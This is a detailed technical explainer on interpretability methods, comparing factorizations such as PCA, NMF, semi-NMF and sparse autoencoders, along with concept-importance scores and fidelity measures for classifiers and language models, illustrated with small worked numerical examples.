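Suppose one channel responds to a dog's head and another to grass, and three photos have the activations (4, 0), (4, 2) and (4, 4). PCA first subtracts the average, (4, 2), which leaves (0, −2), (0, 0) and (0, 2). The only direction with any variance is (0, 1), the grass. If the class score equals the first channel, the grass component has no effect on it. An analyst who looked only at the components would conclude that no concept matters to the class, although the dog's head produces the entire score.

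This happens because PCA subtracts the mean, not because it requires the vectors to be perpendicular. The objective above doesn't subtract the mean, so with perpendicular vectors its solution is, strictly speaking, the SVD. Here the SVD's first vector points along roughly (0.87, 0.50), which includes the head but mixes it with grass.

NMF with two concepts has to return the head alone, (1, 0), because the first photo is zero on the grass channel. The other concept vector isn't determined, since (0, 1) for "grass" and (1, 1) for "head with grass" both fit exactly. PCA would also detect the head if several classes were factorized together, because only some of the images would then contain it.

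### How a sparse autoencoder computes the coefficients

For each new sample, NMF solves an optimisation problem to find the coefficients. A sparse autoencoder computes them in one pass through a small network, which is separate from E, the first part of the classifier. This network is typically a single layer of weights and biases followed by a step that sets many values to zero. The autoencoder then multiplies the coefficients by the dictionary to reconstruct the activations, and training adjusts the network and the dictionary together to reduce the error. Some versions encourage zeros by penalising large coefficients. Others, called TopK, keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero.

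A single pass through the small network is faster but less exact. For the activations (4, 0, 1), non-negative least squares gives 2.5 units of wheel and no road. If the network uses the pseudo-inverse of the dictionary as its weights, it computes 3 and −1, and a ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The reconstruction is then (3, 0, 3), with a squared error of 5, compared with 4.5 for non-negative least squares. Other weights would fit this sample better but would give the wrong coefficients for samples that contain both concepts.

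In return, a sparse autoencoder can learn from far more data because it trains on small batches with the same software as any other neural network. It can process hundreds of millions of samples and return thousands of concepts, often more than the layer has channels. NMF can also produce thousands of concepts if its separate dictionaries for each class are combined. With 25 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, CRAFT would have 25,000 concept vectors for a layer with 2,048 channels.

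Fel and colleagues report measurements for PCA, k-means and NMF, but show a sparse autoencoder's concepts only in a visual example, for the class "rabbit". That autoencoder had just 10 concepts and relied on ReLUs to produce zeros, without a fixed limit on the number of active concepts.

### The comparison on five measures

The team ran the three methods on the penultimate layer of three classifiers, EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. They report using 16,000 images per class. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class (1.28 million across 1,000 classes), so the figure probably counts crops or other variants of the same photos.

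They used five measures:

- Reconstruction error is the size of the residual relative to the activations.
- Sparsity is the share of coefficients that are zero.
- Instability shows how much the concepts change between subsets of 1,000 images. The team paired the vectors from different subsets to match as closely as possible, then compared the directions within each pair.
- Distribution distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the original and the reconstructed activations, which measures how far one would have to move one set of points to turn it into the other. Fel and colleagues call it FID.
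- The out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how far a reconstruction lies from the nearest real activation.

Each cell below gives the values for EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, in that order. Higher is better for sparsity, and lower is better for everything else.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
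| Sparsity | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Instability | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Distribution distance | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| OOD score | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

K-means assigns each sample one concept, so its sparsity of 0.95 implies about 20 concepts. With so few concepts, every method leaves much of the activations unexplained. On ResNet-50, NMF's residual is more than half the size of the activations.

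NMF has the best score outright in only one of the table's 15 combinations of network and measure, the distribution distance on EfficientNetV2, and ties for first place in three others. But it is never alone in last place. Its reconstruction error is only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than PCA's, while that of k-means is 0.11 to 0.12 higher, and its concepts are much more stable than PCA's. Fel and colleagues choose NMF as a compromise and use it for the rest of their paper. Someone who cared mostly about getting the same concepts every time could reasonably choose k-means based on the same table.

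The instability figures probably make k-means look somewhat more stable than it is. All the centres for one class contain that class's typical activations, so centres for different concepts may point in nearly the same direction. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, 2), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.995. If k-means found one of them in one subset and the other in the next, they would count as practically the same concept.

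Some of PCA's instability is real. When two directions have almost the same variance, changing a few images can be enough to rotate the components. But the sign of a component is arbitrary, so a comparison that doesn't allow for flipped signs would treat (1, −1) and (−1, 1) as opposites, although they describe the same component.

The five measures describe how well a dictionary summarises the activations. None of them uses human judgements or the class score, so a method could do well on all five with concepts that people can't recognise or that the network doesn't use.

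### K-means as a stand-in for ACE

The framework uses k-means on activations to represent ACE, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested ICE. Neither comparison includes ACE's segmentation, grey fill, clean-up or trained vectors.

The missing steps could make the results better or worse. A segment is more likely than a whole image to show a single concept, so the limit of one concept per sample should do less harm in ACE than in the table. But ACE discards most of its segments, a loss that k-means on activations avoids.

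The stability result is the hardest to apply to ACE. It describes cluster centres from subsets of 1,000 images, whereas ACE clusters segments from 50 images and scores trained vectors. The FastCAV experiments showed that such vectors can change a lot with the choice of random images, so ACE's scored vectors may be unstable even if k-means is the most stable method in the table.

The NMF results don't represent ICE or CRAFT exactly either. In the framework's description, A has one row per image, while in ICE it has one row per position and in CRAFT one per crop. The table is useful for comparing factorizations, but it doesn't rank the three complete methods.

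### Which layer to factorize

Fel and colleagues observe that ACE, ICE and CRAFT generally use a deep layer without measurements or theory to justify the choice. They therefore repeated the five measurements at the output of each of ResNet-50's four blocks, and the overall trend favoured the last block. Their tests of importance scores also gave better results towards the end of the network.

A late layer may score well partly because it preserves fewer distinctions. In the parachute example, crops of the canopy and crops of the cords had identical activations at a late layer, so one concept reconstructed both perfectly and would probably reappear in every subset of the images. The same crops required two concepts at the earlier layer. The late layer would therefore score better on both reconstruction error and stability, although only the earlier layer separates the canopy from the cords.

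The choice therefore depends on whether the analyst cares more about ICE's exact split of the class score, which needs the last layer, or about separating concepts that have merged by that layer.

### Networks with negative activations

Many newer networks produce negative activations, which NMF can't factorize. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many recent vision models, pass vectors with both positive and negative entries from layer to layer.

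*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) therefore uses semi-NMF, which requires only the coefficients to be non-negative, on models that process both images and text. For an image about which the model predicts a given word or part of a word, it takes the model's internal representation a, keeps the dictionary V fixed, and finds the coefficients u that

minimise ‖a − V u‖² + λ (u(1) + … + u(k)) subject to u ≥ 0

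The second term penalises large coefficients, because any one sample should contain only a few concepts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method also favours sparse coefficients when it learns the dictionary, which can help narrow down the many exact solutions that semi-NMF often has.

In the earlier example, the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) fitted three crops exactly, and so did (3, −1, 2) and (−1, 3, 2). After scaling all the vectors to length 1, the coefficients for the three crops add up to 11.3 with the first dictionary and 15.0 with the second, so the penalty favours the vectors for wheel and road. The scaling is essential because a solver could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the vectors longer and the coefficients smaller.

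### Semi-NMF on language models

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) compares semi-NMF with sparse autoencoders on the MLPs of language models. An MLP is a block in each transformer layer that computes thousands of neuron activations for every token (a word or part of a word). Each neuron has its own output vector, and the MLP sums these vectors, weighted by the activations.

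If each row of A holds the neuron activations for one token, a concept vector from semi-NMF describes a group of neurons that tend to be active together. Multiplying the vector by the MLP's output weights shows what that group adds to the layer's output. To make the groups small, Shafran and colleagues kept only the largest 1% of each vector's entries at every training step (5% for GPT-2 Small) and set the rest to zero.

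The training data was only 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. The team compared the results with large public sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and with small ones they trained on the same sentences.

Their detection test measures whether a description of a concept predicts when it is active. GPT-4o-mini described each semi-NMF concept from the tokens with the highest coefficients. The team then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't, and compared how closely the activations in each group matched the concept vector. The fitting sentences matched better for more than 75% of the semi-NMF concepts. Semi-NMF did about as well as the public sparse autoencoders or better, and it beat the small ones.

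The steering test measures whether a concept vector can change what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues prompted the model with "I think that" and added the vector at seven strengths, once with each sign. They generated eight continuations per setting, 112 in all. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, on fluency. The vector's score came from its best setting.

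Semi-NMF beat the sparse autoencoders at every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method, difference-in-means, which averages the representations of 72 sentences about a concept and subtracts the average for 72 neutral ones. The scores were still modest. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average combined score for concept and fluency ranged from 0.10 at the first layer to 0.45 at the best of the five layers, out of a possible 2.

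Part of the steering result follows from how the team wrote the descriptions. For later layers, they based each description on the tokens whose scores the vector directly raises or lowers most. A vector that raises the scores of sports words would get the description "sports" and then pass the test by making the model write about sports. This makes high steering scores easier to reach for every method, so it may not change their ranking. Even a clear effect shows only that pushing the activations in this direction changes the text, and the model may not rely on the direction without that intervention.

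The comparison with the small autoencoders is also uneven. Sparse autoencoders normally learn from much larger datasets, and the team found training unstable with so few sentences and concepts, even after fitting 252 autoencoders. That supports using semi-NMF when data are scarce, but it is weak evidence about which method is better with plenty of data. The ratings seem reasonably sound, since people who checked 50 of them largely agreed with GPT-4o-mini (rank correlation 0.8).

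An experiment with the days of the week gives stronger evidence about what the neuron groups do. Semi-NMF returned a separate vector for each day, and all seven vectors shared a core of neurons. When Shafran and colleagues amplified this core in GPT-2 Large, the scores of all seven day names rose by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons unique to Sunday raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six. But Tuesday's unique neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5, and Thursday's also raised "Wednesday" slightly.

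The team also built a hierarchy by applying semi-NMF again to the concept vectors. This merged individual days into broader concepts, such as the end of the week. Unlike CRAFT's hierarchy, this one stays within a single layer, so each narrow concept is approximately a weighted sum of broader ones.

All these experiments used at most 500 concepts at the first level. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes semi-NMF as competitive with sparse autoencoders at small scale and notes that large-scale comparisons are limited. Shafran and Geva are co-authors of the survey, so its assessment isn't independent.

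### Sparse autoencoders change from run to run

A larger comparison exists for vision networks. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained sparse autoencoders and two relatives of NMF on activations from the whole of ImageNet. One was semi-NMF. The other was convex-NMF, which requires every concept vector to be a weighted average of real samples. (Their version of the shared objective labels PCA as "ICE", although Zhang and colleagues based ICE on NMF.)

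To measure stability, they trained each method four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They paired the concepts from different runs and averaged the cosine similarities, so a higher value here means greater stability. The results below are for DINOv2, a vision transformer, with 2,000 concepts, about 90% of which are inactive in any sample. The first column is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces. Stable rank is a rough measure of how many directions the dictionary spreads over.

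| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 | 86.8 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU sparse autoencoder | 89.9% | 0.54 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 5.4 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 | 5.9 |

Ordinary sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations much better than semi-NMF, but their concepts change far more between runs. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues take a stability near 0.5 to mean that half the concepts return and half are new. The same average could also mean that every concept returns but points about 57 degrees away from its previous direction. In either case, an analyst who reports the second most important concept for "rabbit" may not find it again after retraining. In one pair of runs, its closest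 match had a similarity of only 0.58.

Their remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, uses the restriction from convex-NMF that each concept vector must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Averaging over every sample would take too much computation, so they first use k-means to reduce the data to 32,000 centres and build the concepts from those. The relaxed version in the table also lets each vector deviate slightly from the average. It explains nearly as much variance as the TopK autoencoder and is about as stable as semi-NMF.

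Stable concepts may still be the wrong ones. The earlier crops with activations (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3) each mix wheel and road, and NMF had many exact answers for them. If the concepts must be averages of these two crops, the only pair that reproduces both exactly is the crops themselves. The restriction makes the answer unique by ruling out the pure wheel and the pure road, because neither appears alone in the data. It is reasonable if most concepts appear nearly alone somewhere in the data, which is more likely in a large dataset.

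The last column gives another reason to doubt the stability figures. By the usual definition, a stable rank of 5.9 means that a single direction accounts for about a sixth of the total squared length of all 2,000 vectors, compared with less than 1% for the TopK autoencoder. Fel and colleagues consider a low stable rank a sign of useful structure, but if many concepts in a dictionary resemble one another, each is also easier to match closely in another run. Matching random dictionaries with the same overall spread would show how much of the 0.93 comes from this resemblance.

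They also checked how closely each class's weights in the final layer match the nearest concept vector. They call this plausibility, though it doesn't measure whether people find an explanation convincing. On ResNet-50, the average similarity was at most 0.33 for TopK and reached 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal autoencoder. A higher value means that the dictionary includes directions the final layer responds to, but not that the concepts explain much. A dictionary that simply listed the class weights would score a perfect 1, yet it would only tell a user that the network saw "zebra" in a picture of a zebra.

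A final test compares all four kinds of method on images with known contents. Fel and colleagues made 12 datasets of collages, each collage showing four objects from a fixed set, such as different gems. They passed the collages through a vision network and used each method to extract as many concepts as there were objects in the set, from 9 to 20. For each object, they found the concept and threshold that best predicted whether the object was present. On ResNet-50's activations, the average accuracy was 76% for k-means, 83% for PCA, 83% for semi-NMF, 82% for TopK and 96% for the archetypal autoencoder.

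The lower figures are less impressive than they look, because always answering "absent" is right 80% of the time when a collage shows four different objects out of 20, and 56% of the time with nine objects. K-means may therefore have recovered little about the individual objects, as expected, since it assigns only one concept to an image of four things. Semi-NMF scored slightly higher than the ordinary sparse autoencoders on all four networks tested.

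The archetypal autoencoder leads by a large margin. Its restriction to averages of real activations can't fully explain this lead, because Convex-NMF has the same restriction and came last on every network.

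## Scoring how much each concept matters to the prediction

None of these factorizations uses the class scores to choose its concepts, so the concepts listed for St Bernards may include grass even if grass has no effect on the output of the head H. To find out which concepts the prediction depends on, Fel and colleagues keep the dictionary V fixed, vary an image's coefficients u, and measure how the class score H(V u) changes.

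Heatmap methods score how much each pixel matters to the prediction, so a formula that scores pixels can usually also score concepts. ACE, ICE and CRAFT use only a few of these formulas, as Fel and colleagues point out in their 2023 framework, which adapts seven more.

### Counting the images whose score would rise

The TCAV score, which ACE uses, starts from a directional derivative. This is the rate at which the class score changes as an image's activations move along a concept vector v. Kim and colleagues scale v to length 1 and define the derivative for an image x as

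S(x) = lim [H(E(x) + ε v) − H(E(x))] / ε = ∇H(E(x)) · v, as ε → 0

where ∇H is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. The TCAV score is the share of images for which this derivative is positive:

TCAV = (images of the class with S(x) > 0) / (all images of the class)

The TCAV score uses only the sign of S(x), although Kim and colleagues mention that one could use its size instead. Suppose a concept has a derivative of 0.1 for nine images and −5 for a tenth. Its TCAV score is 0.9, so it appears to strongly support the class, but its average derivative is −0.41.

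ICE uses the average, although Zhang and colleagues cite TCAV as their source and the 2023 framework lists ICE among the methods that use the TCAV score.

The TCAV score measures how often a concept has a positive effect on the prediction, not how large that effect is, although Ghorbani and colleagues describe it as approximating the concept's "average positive effect". When jerseys come first for "basketball", moving the activations towards the jersey vector would raise the class score in the largest share of images, but the ball could still add more to a typical score. Ghorbani and colleagues note that ACE could use any other importance score instead.

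A derivative also doesn't depend directly on how much of the concept an image contains. A photo with no stripes still has a derivative along the stripe vector, and the photo counts towards the TCAV score like any other.

### With a linear head, the TCAV score is 0 or 1

If the network is split just before its final linear layer, the derivative of the class logit along the concept vector v is w · v for every image, where w holds the class's weights. The TCAV score is the fraction of images with a positive derivative, so it is 1 if w · v is positive and 0 otherwise. The score can therefore only divide 25 concepts into two groups, with no ranking within either group.

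ACE avoids this because it uses the mixed_8 layer of Inception-V3, which is followed by nonlinear layers. It also averages the score over concept vectors trained against different random images, which can give intermediate values even with a linear head. For example, if w · v is positive for 16 of 20 vectors, the average is 0.8. With a linear head, that number would measure disagreement among the vectors, since each vector has the same effect on every image.

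In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues object to gradient-based scores because gradients are noisy, and they expect the noise to grow with the layer's distance from the output. A linear head has no such noise, because its gradient is constant. But at the layer feeding that head, the TCAV score discards the size of the derivative, w · v. ICE keeps this value, so it can still rank concepts there.

### Sensitivity and contribution

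Even an exact derivative may not be what an analyst wants. For example, suppose wheel and road have their usual vectors, v1 = (1, 0, 1) and v2 = (0, 1, 1), and the head has weights (3, 1, 0) and no bias. A photo with 1 unit of wheel and 5 units of road then has activations (1, 5, 6) and a score of 3 + 5 = 8.

An extra unit of wheel would raise the score by 3, and an extra unit of road by 1, so the derivative ranks wheel first. Scaling both vectors to length 1 would divide both numbers by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. But the derivative only measures how fast the score would change with each concept. Road contributed more to this photo's score, supplying 5 of the 8 points, while wheel supplied 3.

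Gradient times input measures the second of these by multiplying each coefficient by its derivative:

importance of concept j = u(j) × ∂H(V u)/∂u(j)

For a linear head, gradient times input equals u(j) (w · v(j)), the same contribution that ICE uses to split a class score. So ICE uses gradient times input when it explains a single image at the last layer, although it ranks concepts for the class using the derivative alone.

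### Shrinking the concepts at random

CRAFT replaces the derivative with larger changes:

1. Draw a mask, which has one random number between 0 and 1 for each concept. The numbers are independent, and all values are equally likely.
2. Multiply each coefficient by its number, so that 0 removes the concept and 1 leaves it unchanged.
3. Rebuild the activations from the new coefficients and pass them to the head.

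Repeating this many times gives a spread of class scores. Let Y be the score and m(j) the mask's number for concept j. The total Sobol index of concept j is

S(j) = E[Var(Y | all mask numbers except m(j))] / Var(Y)

To compute the numerator, we hold the other concepts' numbers fixed, vary only m(j), and measure the variance of the score. The expectation E averages this variance over the other concepts' numbers. All the variation comes from the masks rather than from differences between images, so a dog's head that is equally strong in every photo can still get a high index, although PCA would miss it.

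With a linear head, the score is b + c(1) m(1) + … + c(k) m(k), where b is the bias and c(j) the contribution of concept j. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so concept j adds c(j)²/12 to the variance and

S(j) = c(j)² / (c(1)² + … + c(k)²)

For the photo above, the contributions are 3 and 5. The indices are 9/34, or 0.26, for wheel and 25/34, or 0.74, for road.

For other heads, which have no such formula, CRAFT estimates the index with the Jansen estimator. It computes the score for one mask, redraws only the number for concept j, and computes the score again. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the numerator, because two independent draws have an average squared difference of twice their variance.

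In the example, the mask (0.5, 0.2) gives a score of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Changing the wheel's number from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score to 3.7, and half the squared difference is 0.72. Over many masks, the average of this value approaches 9/12 = 0.75, and dividing by the total variance of 34/12 gives 9/34 again.

The usual scheme needs N × (k + 2) runs of the head for N masks and k concepts. The 2023 framework uses 32 masks and CRAFT uses 25 concepts, which together give 864 runs per image. The encoder only has to run once. CRAFT draws its masks from a sequence that covers the range more evenly than independent random numbers, so it needs fewer masks for a good estimate.

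The index also includes interactions between concepts. Suppose a head adds the amounts of wheel and road, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. A photo with one unit of each concept scores 1, but one unit of either alone scores 0. Under random masks, wheel alone accounts for 40% of the variance in the score, road alone for another 40%, and their interaction for the remaining 20%. Each concept's total index includes the interaction, so both indices are 0.6 and their sum is 1.2.

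In general, the variance splits into a part for every combination of concepts. A concept's total index is the sum of all the parts that involve it. With 25 concepts there are more than 33 million combinations, but the total index can be calculated without working out each part separately.

### A high Sobol index for a concept that counts against the class

The Sobol index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score. Suppose the head's weights are (1, −1, 0), and a photo has 2 units of wheel and 3 units of road. Wheel contributes +2 and road −3, so the score is −1. The indices are 4/13 for wheel and 9/13 for road. Road ranks first, although removing it would raise the score from −1 to 2.

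| Score | Weights (3, 1, 0), amounts (1, 5): wheel, road | Weights (1, −1, 0), amounts (2, 3): wheel, road |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 3, 1 | 1, −1 |
| TCAV score | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 3, 5 | 2, −3 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.31, 0.69 |

The road has the larger influence on the score, so the ranking is correct as a measure of influence. It is misleading if read as a list of the concepts that led the network to predict the class. Similarly, for the astronaut that a network classified as a shovel, a high Sobol index for "ski pants" would not by itself show that the pants raised the shovel score. One would also have to remove the concept and check whether the score rises or falls.

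### When four scores give the best possible order

To decide which of the many formulas to prefer, Fel and colleagues used concept deletion, which sets coefficients to zero in order of claimed importance and records the class score after each step. The score falls quickly if the order is good. Concept insertion starts with every coefficient at zero and restores them, so a good order makes the score rise quickly.

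They proved that four scores give the best possible order on both tests if the head is linear. One is gradient times input, and the others are

- occlusion, which sets one coefficient to zero and records how far the score falls;
- integrated gradients, which scales all the coefficients up from zero together, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the concept's coefficient;
- RISE, which applies random masks but keeps one concept at full strength, and averages the resulting scores.

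For a linear head, occlusion and integrated gradients both equal the contribution c(j). (The paper's derivation gives half of that for integrated gradients, apparently by mistake, but this doesn't affect the order.) RISE gives b + (c(j) + C)/2, where C is the sum of all the contributions. In the photo with contributions of 3 and 5, that is 5.5 for wheel and 6.5 for road, so the order is the same.

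This order is best because, with a linear head, removing a set of concepts lowers the score by exactly the sum of their contributions. Removing the n concepts with the largest contributions therefore gives the lowest score after n removals. The best set of three always contains the best set of two, so a single order is best at every step. Fel and colleagues prove this using matroids, structures for which taking the best remaining item each time is optimal, but sorting the contributions is enough here.

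Any other score that ranks the concepts by contribution is also optimal. The Sobol index gives this ranking when no contribution is negative, because squaring then preserves the order. It fails for the photo with contributions of +2 and −3 because it ranks the road first. Deleting the road first raises the score from −1 to 2 before it falls to 0, while deleting the wheel first lowers it from −1 to −3 before it rises to 0. The derivative fails for the other photo because it ranks the wheel first, and deleting the wheel first leaves a score of 5 instead of 3.

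A second theorem concerns a test called μFidelity, which removes random, equal-sized sets of concepts and correlates the drop in the score with the removed concepts' total importance. The same four importance scores reach a perfect correlation of 1. This requires the importance values to rise in proportion to the contributions as well as rank them correctly. In general, Sobol indices aren't proportional to the contributions, even when every contribution is positive, because they rise with the square of the contribution.

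These results help an analyst choose a score, but they aren't evidence that the concepts are good, because they hold for any dictionary. ICE's exact split also holds for any dictionary, but it includes the residual, which these results leave out. The tests also measure, by design, nearly the same thing as the winning scores. With a linear head, a concept's occlusion score is the drop that the deletion test would record when that concept is removed.

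Both theorems also concern the score of a single class. If a concept adds 5 points to "husky" and 5 to "wolf", removing it lowers both scores by 5 and doesn't change which is higher. To explain why one class scored higher than the other, an analyst could apply the same formulas to the difference between their scores, which is also linear at this layer.

In the rest of the 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues score concepts with integrated gradients instead of the Sobol indices they introduced with CRAFT.

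### At earlier layers the best order can depend on the test

Fel and colleagues stress that their proofs cover only the penultimate layer. If the head isn't linear, the effect of removing a concept depends on which other concepts are still present.

Suppose a head adds the amounts of two similar fur concepts, caps the total at 4, and then adds the amount of a snout concept. A photo with 4 units of each fur concept and 1 unit of the snout concept scores 4 + 1 = 5.

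| Score | First fur | Second fur | Snout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| RISE | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.33 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

Gradient times input gives fur no importance because the total is well above the cap, where a small change has no effect. Occlusion gives the same result because either kind of fur reaches the cap without the other. But fur accounts for 4 of the 5 points. The other three scores reflect this because they also include inputs with less of both kinds of fur. This is a better reason to use CRAFT's random masks than gradient noise is, since the gradient in this example has no noise.

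The masks weaken all the concepts at once, by half on average. The head may never have received such weak activations from a real photo, so its responses to them may be a poor guide to how it processes ordinary images.

The example also shows that for some heads, no single ranking of the concepts is best on both tests. The best deletion order removes both kinds of fur before the snout, giving scores of 5, 1 and 0 after the three steps. The best insertion order restores one kind of fur, then the snout, then the other fur, giving 4, 5 and 5. Deleting in that order gives 5, 4 and 0, the worst result of any order. So a result on one test doesn't settle which concepts matter most.

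### Importance for one image and for a class

The TCAV score describes a whole class, whereas gradient times input and the other three scores in the theorems start from a single image. An average over the class can hide how the network treats an unusual image. Suppose the concept wheel contributes 5 and the concept road contributes 1 in each of nine photos of a class, but wheel contributes 0 and road 4 in a tenth. The averages are 4.5 for wheel and 1.3 for road. They describe the class well but would give the wrong explanation for the tenth photo, where wheel contributes nothing.

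Fel and colleagues therefore score the concepts separately for each image and derive two measures for the class. Prevalence is the number of images in which a concept is the most important one. Reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. In the ten photos, wheel has a prevalence of nine and road has a prevalence of one.

The four main concepts found in a ResNet-50 for the class "lemon" were the texture of the peel, the wedge shape of the fruit, green objects hanging on a tree, and a pile of round, yellow objects. The peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the pile was the most important, the network was right only 40% of the time.

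The scores for single images also help explain mistakes. The network classified an orange as a lemon because the two fruits have a similar peel texture, and it classified a cathedral roof as a lemon because the roof has a wedge-like shape. A ranking for the whole class would put the peel first, so it would explain the roof poorly.

Fel and colleagues show such patterns for many images at once by placing each image on a map according to its importance scores. Images that look different can be close together if the network relied on the same concepts. For "espresso", the groups included latte art, the cup's handle and, most commonly, the coffee in the cup.

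Prevalence counts only the images where a concept contributes the most, so it can be low for a concept that matters in every image. Suppose one concept contributes 4 to every image, while a second contributes 5 to half the images and 0 to the rest, and a third does the reverse. The first concept has the highest average contribution, 4 compared with 2.5 for each of the others, but its prevalence is zero. An analyst should therefore look at average contributions as well.

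The peel accounts for 90% of the images and the other three lemon concepts share the rest, so the pile's 40% reliability may be based on only a few photos. Low reliability also doesn't prove that the concept causes the errors, because photos of piled fruit may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as the small size of each fruit. One could test this by setting the pile's coefficient to zero in the misclassified images and checking whether the network then predicts the right class.

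## Whether the model predicts the same from the reconstructed activations

The Sobol index, and the scores that are optimal for a linear head, measure how the head H responds to the reconstructed activations V u. But the network's prediction comes from the original activations, which also include the residual. If H gives different outputs for the two, the importance scores explain a prediction that the network didn't make. Prediction fidelity is how closely the two outputs match. One can measure it without human judgement by passing both sets of activations through H.

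### ICE's two measures

Zhang and colleagues measure fidelity in two ways. The first is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same:

label agreement = (images with the same predicted label) / (all images)

The second is the relative error of the class score. If s is an image's original score and ŝ its score after reconstruction, then

relative error = Σ |s − ŝ| / Σ |s|

where both sums run over the images. (The published formula adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A relative error doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so it is easier to interpret than a squared error.

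A reconstruction can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. Suppose a photo scores 10 for "husky" and 9.9 for "wolf", and its reconstruction scores 9.9 for "husky" and 10 for "wolf". The husky score is off by only 1%, but the label changes from "husky" to "wolf". If a reconstruction instead halves every score, the relative error is 50% and the label stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested PCA, NMF and k-means on two ResNet-50 networks, one for ImageNet and one for CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. They factorized the output of the last convolutional stage with 5 to 50 concepts, in steps of five. They learned a separate dictionary of concepts for each class from training images and tested it on other images. The experiment took about 1,000 hours of computing.

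PCA had the best fidelity on both measures, NMF came close, and k-means was the worst. Fidelity improved with more concepts, but NMF fell further behind PCA. Zhang and colleagues point out that PCA can use negative values and gets the average activation as an extra term, while NMF has neither advantage.

With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the PCA or NMF reconstructions lowered accuracy by 2 to 5%. The share of predicted labels that changed may be larger, because not every change turns a right answer into a wrong one. If a reconstruction changes six labels in 100, and four go from right to wrong, one from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another, accuracy falls by only three points.

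Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting this loss and using the approximate model instead of the original when correct explanations are essential. The concepts would then account for every prediction exactly. But each dictionary comes from the images of one class, so the approximate model would also need a way to choose one for a photo whose class is unknown.

The classification test also considered only the top five classes as candidates. If a reconstruction gave the highest score to a class outside those five, the test could still count the label as unchanged, so agreement might be lower with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates. The relative error is similarly limited because it measures only changes in the correct class's score, not in the scores of other classes.

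### A small error can change the prediction

PCA has the smallest reconstruction error, so its high fidelity isn't surprising. For a particular image, however, a smaller error doesn't always mean a prediction closer to the original. Suppose a layer has two channels, and the head uses the first channel as the score for "cat" and ten times the second as the score for "dog".

| Activations | Squared error | Cat | Dog | Prediction |
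|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (10, 1.1) | – | 10 | 11 | Dog |
| First reconstruction, (10, 0.9) | 0.04 | 10 | 9 | Cat |
| Second reconstruction, (8, 1.1) | 4 | 8 | 11 | Dog |

The second reconstruction has 100 times the squared error of the first, but only the first changes the label. Minimizing the NMF objective would select the first, because the objective weights errors on both channels equally.

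For a linear head with weights w(dog) and w(cat), the gap between the two scores changes by

(w(dog) − w(cat)) · (â − a)

where a is the original and â the reconstructed activation vector. Only the part of the error that lies along the difference between the weight vectors matters. For the first reconstruction, this is (−1, 10) · (0, −0.2) = −2, so dog goes from leading by 1 to trailing by 1.

### FACE penalises changes in the prediction

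CRAFT and ICE learn their dictionaries without using the head. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add the head's predictions to the NMF objective. Their method, short for Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction, looks for the U and V that

minimise ½ ‖A − U Vᵀ‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q) subject to U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

Here p holds the class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations, and q those from the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares them:

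KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) log (p(c) / q(c))

where the sum runs over all classes c. It is zero if the probabilities are identical, and it is large if q gives a low probability to a class that p considers likely. The user sets the weight λ.

In the example above, the original probabilities are 27% for cat and 73% for dog. The first reconstruction reverses them, for a divergence of 0.46. The second gives 5% and 95%, for a divergence of 0.27. Including the factor ½, the FACE objective is 0.02 + 0.46 λ for the first and 2 + 0.27 λ for the second, so the second has the lower objective only if λ is above roughly 10.

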